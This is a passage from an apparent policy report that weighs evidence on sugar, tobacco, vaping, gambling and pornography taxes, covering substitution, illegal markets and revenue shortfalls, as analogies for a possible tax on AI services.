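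Prices rose for the drinks that kept their sugar. Full-sugar colas went up by 36 to 41 pence a litre, although the levy with value-added tax came to only 29 pence. Weekly sales of these colas in supermarket-size bottles fell by about 2.5 million litres, or 20%, while sales of diet colas rose by 2.1 million. The British design had an advantage over Philadelphia's because the obvious substitute, diet cola, was untaxed and sugar-free. Sales of energy drinks kept growing despite the higher price.

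Altogether, Dickson and colleagues estimate that the levy cut intake from soft drinks by about 6,600 calories per person per year, or 18 a day. In their main data, new recipes account for about 84% of the reduction and higher prices for the rest. Kemp works for AG Barr, the drinks maker that supplied the sales data, and the company might welcome a finding that manufacturers' changes mattered more than higher prices. But the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) cites separate evidence that supports this finding. A study of supermarket websites found that the share of soft drinks above the 5-gram line fell from 51.7% before the announcement to 17.9% in February 2019. Average sugar in the drinks covered by the levy fell by 47% between 2015 and 2024.

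Dickson and colleagues think the sharp tax threshold at 5 grams helped drink makers to cut sugar together. A company that cuts sugar on its own risks losing customers to a sweeter rival. The large tax saving at one well-known point made it likely that rivals would cut to the same level. A tax that rose smoothly with each gram would have left companies guessing how far the others would go.

A fixed threshold gives drink makers certainty but little reason to cut sugar further once they are below it. Drinks with 4.5 to 5 grams of sugar per 100ml made up 2% of litres sold before the levy and 10% afterwards, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British economic research group. A tax that rose with each gram of sugar would have kept rewarding cuts below that level.

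The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million forecast. Unlike Uganda's, this shortfall came from makers cutting the sugar in their drinks, as the government wanted.

### Lowering the line from 2028

In November 2025 the government announced that the levy will start at 4.5 grams from January 2028 and will also cover sweetened milk drinks and plant-based substitutes. It had proposed 4 grams and a start in April 2027, but makers said that cutting sugar further would be technically hard and that customers might reject the taste. The rates now rise with inflation and had reached 19.4 and 25.9 pence per litre by March 2026.

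The IFS expects these changes to cut intake by only about 0.3 calories per person per day, compared with 18 for the original levy. They bring fewer drinks into the tax than the original levy did, and most of the newly taxed drinks have less sugar to remove. Recipe changes may also make the reform less effective. If a maker cuts a drink's sugar from 4.9 grams to 4.4, the drink avoids the tax and its price stays the same. Its buyers then have no new reason to switch to a diet version, which would have cut their sugar by far more than half a gram. The reform also makes very sugary drinks cheaper relative to the newly taxed ones.

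A higher charge on the sweetest drinks would reach the heaviest consumers more directly. The IFS calculates that adding 7 pence to the upper rate would cut sugar by as much as the planned reform for the average person, and by about half as much again in the households that consume the most. BMJ Group's *Changes to UK soft drinks tax are a missed opportunity* criticises the government for not consulting on a new top band for drinks with 10 grams or more.

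Other countries are still adopting the banded design. Henry (2026) reported in October, in *Germany approves draft sugar tax on soft drinks*, that Germany's draft tax sets its rates by sugar content. The government has reportedly delayed the start by six months (Holland (2026), *Germany 'delays implementation of sugar tax'*). Researchers in Ireland concluded in June 2026 that the country's tax had worked, and they want higher rates to push manufacturers to cut more sugar (Walsh (2026), *Ireland's sugar tax on soft drinks worked*).

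### Health

Lower sugar sales do not guarantee better health, because people may get the sugar elsewhere or the change may be too small to matter. Dickson and colleagues had no data on people's weight, but they calculate that an overweight adult who consumed 6,600 fewer calories a year and changed nothing else would lose two to four pounds.

Rogers, Cummins and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between trajectories of obesity prevalence in English primary school children*, used England's measurements of about a million schoolchildren a year, at ages 4 to 5 and 10 to 11. They projected the trend in obesity from before the UK soft drinks levy was announced and compared it with the figures in November 2019, 19 months after the levy began. Among girls aged 10 to 11, obesity was 1.6 percentage points lower than projected, and 2.4 points lower in the most deprived areas. Among boys of that age,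 it did not differ from the projection overall, but it was 1.6 points higher than projected in the least deprived areas. Among the younger children, there was no overall difference from the projection.

The levy may have helped older girls, but it is hard to see why it would not also have helped boys, who drink more sugary drinks. The projection also wasn't based on an untaxed comparison group, so other changes between 2016 and 2019 could have affected the results. Rogers and colleagues note that earlier studies of such taxes elsewhere found either no overall effect on young people's weight or modest effects in particular groups.

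Tooth decay may offer better evidence, since sugar damages teeth directly. The UK government cites research that found 12% fewer hospital admissions to remove decayed teeth among children under 19 than would have been expected without the tax, and 28.6% fewer among those under five. Obesity is still rising. In the 2024/25 school year, 10.5% of children in England were obese when they started school, the highest share since measurements began in 2006, apart from a peak during the pandemic.

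### Does a sin tax hurt the poor?

Sin taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. In *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky argue that a tax can still leave poor buyers better off. People who underestimate the harm of a drink, or who can't resist it, buy more than they would choose on reflection. A tax that makes them cut back does them some good, and poor buyers gain more if they make bigger mistakes or respond more to the price. The government can also return the money it raises.

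An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last step. Three people buy sugary drinks, and a tax of 50 cents a bottle makes each buy 30% fewer. Each bottle does 50 cents of harm to the drinker's future health. Ann, who is poor, and Ben, who is rich, ignore this harm when they shop. Cal, who is also poor, already takes it into account. The third column combines the harm each person avoids with the pleasure they give up.

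| Buyer | Tax paid | Effect of drinking less | Result with no refund | Revenue shared equally | Revenue shared by Ann and Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (10 bottles a month before the tax) | $3.50 | +$0.75 | −$2.75 | +$0.05 | +$1.45 |
| Ben (4 bottles) | $1.40 | +$0.30 | −$1.10 | +$1.70 | −$1.10 |
| Cal (10 bottles) | $3.50 | −$0.75 | −$4.25 | −$1.45 | −$0.05 |

With no refund, all three are worse off, because the tax they pay is larger than its benefit to them. If the revenue is shared equally, Ben gains most, since he pays the least tax. Ann's gain is clear only when the money goes to poorer people. If she had been ignoring $2 of harm per bottle, she would have gained even with no refund, so the argument for the tax is strongest where buyers make large mistakes.

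The main objection is that shops charge everyone the same, so people like Cal, who know the risk and like cola anyway, pay more. The IFS makes this point about the British levy, while accepting that a tax can improve other people's decisions. The number of people like Ann is hard to measure. The IFS reports an estimate by Allcott and colleagues that the average American household would drink 38% to 48% fewer soft drinks if it knew as much about nutrition as a dietician and had perfect self-control. That suggests large mistakes, but only if any difference in self-control counts as a mistake rather than a taste.

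Evidence on how poorer shoppers respond is mixed. In Seiler and colleagues' data, sales fell less in low-income parts of Philadelphia, probably because fewer people there own cars and could drive to the suburbs. They kept buying in the city and paid the tax. But *Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Association With Prices, Purchasing, and Individual-Level Substitution*, which followed cardholders at a national pharmacy chain, found that purchases per visit fell by 12.7% among people who shopped mainly in low-income areas and by 7.3% among the rest. The pharmacy data miss trips to other shops, so they are weaker evidence of who avoided the tax. Both studies cover a tax that people could legally avoid with a short drive. A national tax largely prevents this, although people can still avoid cigarette taxes by buying from illegal sellers.

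Changing the recipe avoids much of the problem, because most British buyers, rich and poor, now get less sugar without paying more. Dickson and colleagues point out that this also leaves little revenue to return, so a government cannot count on such a tax to fund large refunds. The people still worse off are those who preferred the old taste and those who still buy full-sugar cola at the higher price.

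The British levy led makers to change their drinks because it taxed sugar, which is easy to measure and which they knew how to remove. AI has nothing comparable to tax. Token counts and the amount of computing used to train a model do not track harm, and the share of dangerous requests a model refuses depends on which requests the tester tries. A tax tied to such a test might lead companies to tune their models to pass it, much as drinks makers cut sugar to just under the 5-gram threshold.

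## Tobacco and vaping taxes, and the illegal market

Higher tobacco taxes reduce smoking. When cigarettes cost more, some smokers quit, others smoke less and fewer people start. In rich countries, estimates of how much a 10% price rise cuts smoking range from about 2% to 6% and cluster around 4%, according to Tobacconomics (2017), a research programme on the economics of tobacco. In poorer countries they cluster around 5%. Young people and people on low incomes generally respond more than others, and the US National Cancer Institute's *The Economics of Tobacco and Tobacco Control* also describes a particularly strong effect on the young.

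These taxes also raise money, because smoking falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Suppose a pack costs $10, of which $6 is tax, and the government adds another dollar. Smokers buy 4% fewer packs, but each pack brings in $7, so revenue rises 12%. A government can repeat this for years, as long as smokers have nowhere else to buy.

### Australia's rising tax and falling revenue

Australia raised its tobacco excise, a tax on each cigarette, year after year, by a total of 112% between 2017 and 2025 (AAP, *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*). By June 2026 the tax was about A$1.50 a cigarette, or A$30 on a pack of 20 (The Straits Times, *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges*, 2026). A legal pack can cost A$50 and an illegal one as little as A$15 (AAP, *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*). Because A$15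 is only half the tax on a legal pack, a legal shop could not match that price without losing money, even if it got the cigarettes for free.

Australia's tobacco excise revenue peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20. It fell to A$12.6 billion in 2022–23 and A$7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis* in the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter. Shteyman's *Up in smoke* reported that the May 2026 budget forecast A$4.1 billion for 2025–26, a quarter of the peak and A$1.3 billion less than the government had expected five months earlier. Fewer people smoke than in 2019, but the Riverine Herald, a regional newspaper, blamed illegal sales for most of the loss.

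The usual elasticity cannot explain a fall this large. Legal prices have almost tripled since late 2016. With a constant elasticity of 0.4, tripling the price would cut consumption to 3^(−0.4), or 64%, of its earlier level, ignoring inflation and population growth. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) estimates that legal consumption fell to less than a third of its 2017 level. Many smokers kept buying tobacco but stopped paying the tax, like the Philadelphians who bought their soda in the suburbs.

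### Measuring illegal tobacco in sewage

Illegal sellers keep no public records, so the best estimates of illegal tobacco use come from wastewater. The body breaks nicotine down into other substances, which laboratories can measure there. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* is based on samples taken from up to 55 treatment plants between 2017 and 2023. The researchers also measured anabasine, a substance specific to tobacco, to separate smoking from vaping. They then compared total tobacco use with legal sales to estimate how much was illegal. Illegal use rose from about 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes over the period while total tobacco use fell, according to the University of Queensland's *Wastewater samples reveal soaring illicit tobacco trends* (2026). The share of nicotine from vapes and other products rose from 5.4% to 26.3%.

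The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) also analysed sewage, from 60 treatment plants, but counted nicotine from every source, including vapes, pouches and nicotine gum. It then used supermarket and tax records and a statistical model to divide the total between products. Its estimates and those of two other government bodies differ widely.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Illegal share |
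|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Taxation Office | 2023–24 | Tobacco | about 25% |
| Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner | 2024–25 | Tobacco | 55% (range 50–60%) |
| ABS, matched to the commissioner's scope and period | 2024–25 | Tobacco | 69% |
| ABS, all nicotine | 2025 | Tobacco, vapes and other nicotine products | 80% |

The Tax Office has warned that its method may underestimate the illegal market and is reviewing it, according to *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by the opposition parties' Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco. Vapes and other products account for most of the gap between the ABS's two figures, and newer data for some of it. On the widest measure, illegal sellers supplied 12% of the nicotine used in 2017. If total use that year is set at 100 units, it rose to almost 140 by 2025, as illegal supply grew from 12 units to about 112 and legal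 supply fell from 88 to about 28.

Public health researchers often distrust high estimates of the illegal market, because tobacco companies use them to argue against taxes. In *Big Tobacco using organised crime boom to undermine public health*, Watts (2026) accuses the companies of using the illegal market to lobby the Australian government. Manufacturers overstate the United Kingdom's illegal market threefold, according to *Beyond the headlines*, by the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. These are good reasons to doubt industry figures, but the sewage estimates come from a university and the Australian Bureau of Statistics. They still depend on assumptions about how much nicotine each product leaves in the body, and the Bureau calls its own results experimental.

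The estimates of lost revenue need more caution. The commissioner puts the excise evaded in 2024–25 at between A$7.7 billion and A$11.8 billion, according to AAP's *Dodgy darts more prevalent than legal cigs in Australia*. That is roughly the tax that would have been due if smokers had bought every illegal cigarette legally, but they would have bought many fewer at the higher legal price. At a price elasticity of 0.4, raising the price of a pack from A$15 to A$50 would cut consumption by nearly 40%.

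### Fewer smokers, more nicotine

Australia's 2025 household drug survey, which questioned more than 17,500 people, suggests that the country's campaign against smoking is still working. Daily smoking fell to 5.6% of people, from 8.3% in 2022–23 and 19.5% in 2001, according to DB Recovery Resources' *Australia* (2026). Vaping also fell, SBS News reported. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics found that nicotine use per person rose by 22% between 2017 and 2025, with most of the increase since 2021.

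Chapman, a public health researcher who defends the survey, points out that the ABS cannot tell whether more people are using nicotine or the same people are using more. Both results could be true if remaining smokers are smoking more, which would be unsurprising when a pack costs A$15 instead of A$50. The health gain would then be smaller than the fall in the number of smokers suggests.

The survey may also miss some illegal smoking. In it, 34% of smokers reported buying illegal tobacco in the previous three months. If illegal tobacco is 55% of the market, those smokers would have to smoke at least 2.4 times as much as the others, even if they never bought a legal pack. If it is 69%, the ratio would have to be at least 4.3. Heavy smokers save the most by buying cheap packs, but a ratio above four is hard to believe. Either some respondents hid what they bought or did not recognise it as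 illegal, or the sewage estimates are too high.

The price still persuades some people to stop. Cost was the most common reason people in the survey gave for quitting or cutting down, at 48%, down from 53%, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union. Smoking fell by more than two-thirds over two decades of rising taxes. Another increase would apply to less than half of the tobacco that Australians now smoke, so its effect could differ.

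### Tax, enforcement or the limits on vapes

Those who blame the tax argue that it makes smuggling profitable. Oxford Economics' *Reset excise and strengthen enforcement to cut illicit tobacco* estimates that the gap between legal and illegal prices widened from A$11 to A$47 over a decade. The consultancy relied partly on data from retailers and a large manufacturer, both of which would gain from a lower tax. Prices reported by AAP imply a smaller gap of about A$35, still more than enough to reward smuggling.

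In September 2026 the opposition Coalition proposed sharply cutting the tobacco excise. The cut would have to be very deep to remove the incentive to buy illegal cigarettes. Halving the tax would take about A$16.50 off a pack, including sales tax, so the most expensive legal pack would still cost more than twice as much as an illegal one. Legal sales would then have to double to keep revenue steady. If 69% of the market is illegal, as the ABS estimates, legal sellers would need to win back almost half of those sales. Smokers who now pay the full price would also have less reason to quit.

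Britain is the main counterexample to the claim that high taxes inevitably create a large illegal market. The number of illegal cigarettes smoked there each year has fallen by almost 90% since 2000, while prices more than tripled, according to ASH findings summarised in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Beyond the headlines* (2026). Part of the fall is due to there being fewer smokers, and ASH campaigns for high taxes, but Britain's record still shows that a government can raise tobacco taxes for a long time without losing control of the market. Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) makes the same argument against the Coalition's plan.

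Researchers who oppose a tax cut tend to blame weak enforcement for the illegal market. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026) describes Australia's controls on the sale and supply of tobacco as weak compared with its rules on packaging and advertising. More than half of the respondents who bought illegal branded products got them from a tobacconist, so much of the trade takes place in shops that inspectors could visit. Victoria, the second most populous state, did not introduce a bill to let police and its tobacco regulator issue closure notices until June 2026. Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show need for urgent enforcement crackdown* calls for more enforcement and more help for people to quit.

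Enforcement at the border has not been enough. Officers seized 2.53 billion cigarettes in 2024–25, nearly as many as the roughly 2.7 billion legal sales implied by the excise forecast for the following year. The border force has said that it "can't seize this problem away". The University of Sydney's *Tobacco excise revenue has tanked* (2025) reports that the federal government committed A$188 million to enforcement in one budget and A$156 million in the next. Both sums are small compared with the billions that sellers gain by not paying the tax.

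A third explanation is that Australia left smokers without an easy legal alternative. Ordinary shops were not allowed to sell nicotine vapes even before July 2024, and since then only pharmacies can legally sell any vapes. Sellers of illegal vapes already had customers, suppliers and premises, so they could add cigarettes. The 2024 rules cannot have started the growth in illegal tobacco use, since the University of Queensland team found that it had more than doubled by April 2023. No study has separated the effect of the older restrictions from that of the tax.

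The most likely account combines these explanations. The tax made smuggling very profitable, and weak control of shops made illegal tobacco easy to buy. Once most smokers know where to find a cheap illegal pack, neither a lower tax nor better enforcement is likely to bring them back to the legal market quickly.

### Vaping taxes in the United States

In Australia, untaxed cigarettes are no safer than taxed ones. American taxes on vapes raise a harder problem, because people may switch to cigarettes. Vaping harms the lungs and heart, but cigarettes appear to be more harmful and kill about 480,000 Americans a year, according to *Are E-Cigarette Taxes Losing their Bite?* (Dave, Krishna and colleagues, 2025). By November 2025, 33 states and the District of Columbia taxed vapes. Some charged less than ten cents per millilitre of liquid and others more than two dollars.

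Using shop scanner data, Chad Cotti and colleagues found in 2022 that sellers passed about 90% of vaping taxes on to buyers and that vape sales fell. To learn how the taxes affect smoking, researchers compare changes in smoking between states that raised the tax and states that did not, much as the study of Uganda's mobile money tax compared districts. The comparison can mislead if states adopt other measures against nicotine at the same time.

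A 2023 study led by Rahi Abouk, as summarised by Dave and colleagues, found that a $1 increase in the vaping tax cut the share of teenagers who had vaped in the past month by 2 to 7 percentage points. The share who had smoked a cigarette rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points, an increase of 10% to 20%. *The Effect of Ecigarette Taxes on Prepregnancy and Prenatal Smoking*, by Abouk, Adams and colleagues, found a similar switch from vaping to smoking in records of nearly all US births conceived between 2013 and 2019. Where states taxed vapes, fewer women vaped before pregnancy and in the last three months, but more smoked before and during pregnancy.

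The benefit of the tax has since shrunk. Dave and colleagues estimate that a $1 increase lowered teenage vaping by 5.7 points in 2015–2019, but by only 2.4 points when they extend the data to 2023. They suggest that teenagers who were easy to deter had already stopped, leaving a group more addicted and more willing to take risks. Some also get vapes from friends or other informal sources, where the tax matters less. The switch to cigarettes did not shrink, and may have grown somewhat. One of the researchers has received a grant, through a university foundation, from Global Action to End Smoking, which the cigarette maker Philip Morris International used to fund under an earlier name. The organisation had no part in the analysis.

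Not every study finds that higher vape prices lead people to smoke instead. Shaoying Ma and colleagues studied 700 American adults who vape, and found that the highest prices cut vape sales by about half without a statistically significant rise in smoking (HealthDay's *E-cigarette taxes won't necessarily cause an increase in smoking, study says* (2026)). But a sample of 700 could easily miss a modest switch to smoking, and a sample of current vapers leaves out smokers who would have moved to vaping had it stayed cheap. Filter, a magazine whose publisher has taken grants from the vape maker Juul, reports that 16 of 18 real-world US studies of vape taxes or regulations did find people switching.

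Restrictions on flavoured vapes, which are bans rather than taxes, seem to have a similar effect. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* covered 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29. State restrictions were associated with a fall of 3.6 percentage points in daily vaping and a rise of 2.2 percentage points in daily smoking, according to the review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*. Smoking was falling fast in this age group, so the restrictions slowed the decline but did not reverse it. A later study, *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, also linked the restrictions to more smoking among young people, but found that the effect faded somewhat over time.

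### When the taxed product is the safer one

A vape tax can raise total harm if enough of the people it deters turn to something worse, just as an AI tax can if it moves harmful use to models with weaker safeguards. For example, if one person starts smoking for every four who stop vaping, total harm falls only if vaping is more than a quarter as harmful as smoking.

The American estimates imply the following thresholds.

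| Evidence | Fall in vaping | Rise in smoking | Harm falls only if vaping is more than this harmful, relative to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 tax, teenagers, low estimates | 2 points | 0.5 points | 25% |
| $1 tax, teenagers, high estimates | 7 points | 1.5 points | 21% |
| Flavour restrictions, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 points | 2.2 points | 61% |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that the low estimates belong together and so do the high ones. If the smaller effect on vaping that Dave and colleagues found for 2015–2023 comes with the same rise in smoking, the threshold for the tax is somewhere between 21% and 63%. So the tax has probably become harder to justify as a health measure for teenagers, even though vaping rates have fallen a lot.

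These thresholds are rough. The teenage figures count anyone who smoked in the past month, so a teenager who had one cigarette at a party counts the same as a daily smoker. The thresholds also leave out later effects. A teenager kept from vaping may avoid years of addiction, and some would otherwise have gone on to cigarettes. Counting these effects would make the tax look better than it does in the table.

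A government that can tax both cigarettes and vapes can keep vapes cheaper, to avoid pushing vapers towards cigarettes. It can raise the cigarette tax whenever it raises the vape tax, or tax each product in proportion to its harm, much as the British levy sets higher rates for sweeter drinks. This fails when the more harmful product escapes the tax, as illegal cigarettes do.

That remedy would not be available for a token tax either, because the tax would fall on supervised services and miss open-weight models that people run on their own computers, possibly with fewer safeguards. Running a capable model takes hardware and some skill, unlike buying an illegal cigarette, but it would be legal, so the threat of a fine would not deter anyone.

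## Taxes on online gambling and pornography

Of the products that governments single out for sin taxes, online gambling and pornography are the closest to AI services, because they are digital and users can easily switch to an unlicensed foreign supplier. An Australian smoker who wants to avoid the tobacco tax has to find a shop that sells illegal cigarettes, while an online gambler or pornography user only has to open a website that ignores local law.

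### What a gambling tax changes for the player

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom mostly tax what a gambling company keeps after paying out prizes. The price to the player is the share of each stake that they lose on average. If an online slot machine returns 96 cents of every euro staked, a one-euro spin costs the player four cents on average. Raising the tax on those four cents from 21% to 40%, as Britain did in 2026, cuts the company's share from 3.16 cents to 2.4. To get back to 3.16, the company would have to keep 5.27 cents before tax and return about 95.

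The price of a spin would then have risen by almost a third, but few players would notice, because luck changes their balance by far more in an evening. Companies can also offer smaller bonuses, cut other costs or accept less profit. The gap between taxed and untaxed prices is therefore much harder to see than the A$35 gap between a legal and an illegal pack of cigarettes in Australia. A company's revenue can also rise while people gamble less, because revenue measures what players lose, not what they stake.

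### The Dutch tax rise against its forecast

To increase revenue, the Netherlands raised its gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% in January 2026. The government expected an extra €108 million in 2025 and €216 million a year from 2026, in 2026 prices. *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), which the Dutch gambling regulator (the Kansspelautoriteit, or Ksa) wrote with the finance ministry, estimates that receipts rose by €2 million in 2025 and projects a rise of €57 million for 2026, based on the first quarter.

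Much of the shortfall came from new limits on deposits. From October 2024, three months before the first tax rise, players aged 18 to 23 could deposit no more than €300 a month, net of withdrawals, and older players no more than €700, unless they could show that they could afford more. Licensed online revenue then fell sharply. Extra betting on that summer's European football championship had also raised the 2024 receipts. The Ksa and the ministry estimated what 2024 would have brought in with the new limits and without the championship, which lowered the starting point from €1,034 million to €953 million.

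| Extra gambling tax compared with 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Government forecast | €108 million | €216 million |
| Change in receipts | €2 million | €57 million |
| Change after allowing for the deposit rules and the football | €83 million | €138 million |
| Change if the taxed amount had stayed the same | €116 million | €228 million |

The last two rows differ because the taxable amount shrank. Receipts of €953 million at 30.5% imply a taxable amount of about €3.12 billion, and another 7.3 percentage points on that would raise €228 million. But the €1,091 million projected for 2026, at 37.8%, implies a taxable amount of only €2.89 billion. This 8% drop costs the government €90 million.

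The tax probably caused only part of that 8%. The calculation adjusts only for the deposit rules and the football, so the 8% still includes the effects of everything else, such as the regulator's closer supervision of how companies check what players can afford and the long decline of amusement arcades. Revenue from arcades and from slot machines in bars fell from €941 million in 2019 to €654 million in 2024, before either tax rise.

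The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, puts the behavioural effect at around 20% (Driessen, 2026, *CPB*). In budget forecasts, this usually means the share of the extra revenue lost because people and companies changed what they did. If that is the meaning here, the matching shares in the table are 28% for 2025 and 39% for 2026. The CPB used figures from the first half of 2025, when companies had had little time to adjust.

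The government also loses money as the owner of Holland Casino, which runs the country's casinos, and as the main shareholder in the national lottery company. The Ksa and the ministry estimate that the tax rises will cut the two companies' profits and licence payments by about €88 million in 2026. If the companies would otherwise have paid all of that to the state in tax, dividends and licence payments, the gain of €138 million would shrink to about €50 million.

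Noeken (2026) reports in *Holland Casino boekt verlies van € 6,1 miljoen* that Holland Casino lost €6.1 million in the first half of 2026 and blames the latest tax increase for €13.8 million of extra cost in that period. The company would gain from a lower tax, but its figure is close to the roughly €13.5 million that the official estimate implies for the same half-year.

The September 2026 budget puts expected receipts from the tax at €1.217 billion, including €89 million from an administrative shift, according to Noeken's *Miljoenennota 2027* (2026). Without the shift, receipts would be about 8% higher than in 2025, although the rate rose by more than 10%.

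### Separating the tax from the deposit limits and advertising bans

Licensed online gambling revenue hardly changed when the tax went up, from €600 million in the first half of 2025 to €602 million in the second, according to Ksa's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026). *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports that it rose to about €670 million in the first half of 2026, with the tax at 37.8%. The football World Cup probably explains some of that rise, but revenue in the first three months, before the tournament, was already €321 million, more than in an average quarter of 2025.

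Revenue was flat in 2025, while licensed online gambling in the European Union grew by 11%, according to the data company H2 Gambling Capital. The deposit rules are the most likely reason revenue didn't grow, because it dropped when they took effect and then stayed level through the first tax rise.

The effect of advertising bans is harder to isolate because they came in stages. From July 2024, gambling companies could no longer sponsor television programmes and events, and from July 2025 they could no longer sponsor sports clubs and shirts. Stricter rules also limit advertising to people under 24. If these rules worked well, the number of accounts should jump at 24, but the Ksa found little difference between people aged 19 to 23 and those aged 24 to 27, and concluded that the rules do not have much effect.

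The deposit rules reduced extreme losses, as intended, but players have found a partial way round them. The limit applies to each account, so a person with three accounts can lose far more than it was meant to allow. The number of accounts in use rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million between the first and second halves of 2025, while the number of players fell slightly. The average loss was €73 a month per account, or about €200 per person when the same revenue is divided among the roughly 500,000 people who played with licensed sites in a typical month.

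Amusement arcades and casinos show more signs of strain. Visits fell by 11% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and two arcade chains that closed branches named the tax as one of their reasons. These venues have rent and staff to pay, so a tax on revenue can close them even if no customer reacts to it. All licensed gambling, online and offline, brought in €4.1 billion in 2025, down from €4.3 billion in 2024, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*.

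### How much gambling stays with licensed sites

For late 2025, the Ksa estimated that 91% of online gamblers used only licensed sites, or 95% including those who also used unlicensed ones. But by its estimate, only 53% of the money players lost went to licensed companies.

The count of players is based on about 6,000 people who let a research company track the sites they visit through software on their phones and computers. Only around 300 of them gamble online, so the estimate of illegal players depends on perhaps 30 people. The estimate of money is based on how often people search for each site on Google. The Ksa excluded three illegal sites because their search numbers had risen so steeply that it suspected manipulation.

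If 50,000 people a month used illegal sites and accounted for 47% of all the money lost, they lost almost €1,800 each, about nine times as much as the average licensed player. Some of this difference is probably real. Players who want to risk losing more than €700 a month have a reason to leave licensed sites, and so do people on Cruks, the national register of people barred from gambling, which licensed sites must check at every login. But people who gamble illegally may be less willing to install tracking software. The panel would then miss some of them, and their actual average loss would be smaller.

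The regulator later gave a more favourable estimate. In October 2026 it put the licensed share of money at 59% for 2025, up from 54% in 2024, Evans reports. If that is right, licensed companies gained market share in the first year of the higher tax, even with deposit limits in force. However, the Ksa regularly revises its methods, and its earlier estimate of 53% covers half of the same year, so the five-point gain may not be real. *KSA Chairman* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, said that half of every euro goes to illegal sites and that it was naive to expect a national regulator to beat a cross-border market.

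Everyone who publishes estimates of the illegal market has an interest in the result. Licensed gambling companies have the same reason as tobacco companies to overstate it, and a regulator can use a high estimate to ask for stronger powers. The finance ministry would rather report that its tax worked, so its admission that the tax missed its target is more believable. The Ksa and the ministry decline to say how much the tax contributed to the illegal market, because the licensed share had started to fall before the first increase and too many other rules changed at the same time to isolate its effect.

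### Britain's 40% duty

Britain made a much larger change on 1 April 2026, when it raised remote gaming duty, the tax on online casino games, from 21% to 40% of what companies win from players (Mason, 2026, *Britain's 40% Gaming Duty Is Shifting Online Gambling's Margin*). The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster, had expected that by the end of the decade, changes in behaviour would reduce the revenue from that year's gambling duty increases by about a third. It assumed that companies would pass most of the cost on to players and that some players would move to illegal sites.

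Early receipts were higher than that forecast might suggest. In July 2026, the first month to reflect the new rate, the duty brought in £590 million, 108% more than a year earlier (Tupikova, 2026, *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*). The rate change alone would have raised receipts by 90%, so the taxable amount must have grown by about 9%. *UK Remote Gaming Duty Now Half Of All Gambling Tax Receipts* (2026) reports that the duty supplied 50% of the country's gambling tax between April and July.

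Some players may still have left, because online casinos had been growing faster. Their revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). Had that growth continued, the July receipts would have been about £620 million, £30 million more than they were. That shortfall is a tenth of the extra money that the higher rate would then have raised, not a third.

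That is a rough comparison based on one payment, and growth might have slowed anyway. Companies may also have kept more of each stake, which would raise receipts while people gambled less. The Gambling Commission, the British regulator, recorded £1.6 billion of online casino revenue for April to June (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission*). This figure agrees with the tax receipts but has the same weakness, because it also measures what players lost rather than how much they staked.

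The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents licensed companies, warned that unlicensed bookmakers could take £1 billion in Premier League bets in a season. Tupikova (2026), in *The BGC Puts £1bn on the Black Market*, calls the number arguable. The figure counts stakes, most of which bookmakers return as winnings, so it can't be compared with £1.6 billion of casino revenue. The 40% duty also does not apply to football bets. The Council may be right that the illegal market is growing, but its figure is weak evidence about the effect of this tax.

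### American taxes and age checks on adult websites

Some American lawmakers want to tax pornography in the same way. In 2024 Alabama passed a 10% tax on adult sites' receipts from material produced, sold or based in the state, in a law that also requires the sites to check visitors' ages. Legislators in Utah and Pennsylvania have proposed similar taxes. Alabama's tax probably raises little, because most viewing is free, sites that block visitors from Alabama sell nothing there, and foreign sites that ignore the age check are unlikely to file a tax return. Even an exact revenue figure would not show how viewers respond to price, because the age checks also changed their access to the sites.

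Age checks have produced much better evidence. They require a document instead of money and raise no revenue. Many large sites, including Pornhub, responded by blocking everyone in the states concerned. This pushed viewers away much more strongly than a 10% tax would, so their reactions show where people go when they leave, but not how many would leave because of a tax.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) studied Louisiana, whose law took effect in January 2023, and 17 states that followed it. They used Google Trends, which shows how often people in each state search for a term. They compared each state with a law to a synthetic control, as Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld did for Uganda. They registered their method in advance, then repeated the analysis with many other reasonable models to check that the result did not depend on the model they chose.

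*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reports that, three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. A version of the study appeared in a journal in January 2026 as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*.

Searches are an imperfect measure of viewing. Regular visitors to a site may never search for it, and people mostly search when looking for something new, which may exaggerate the move to the other site. Google would also usually record VPN users as being in another state, so the 51% includes people who kept visiting the same site through a VPN.

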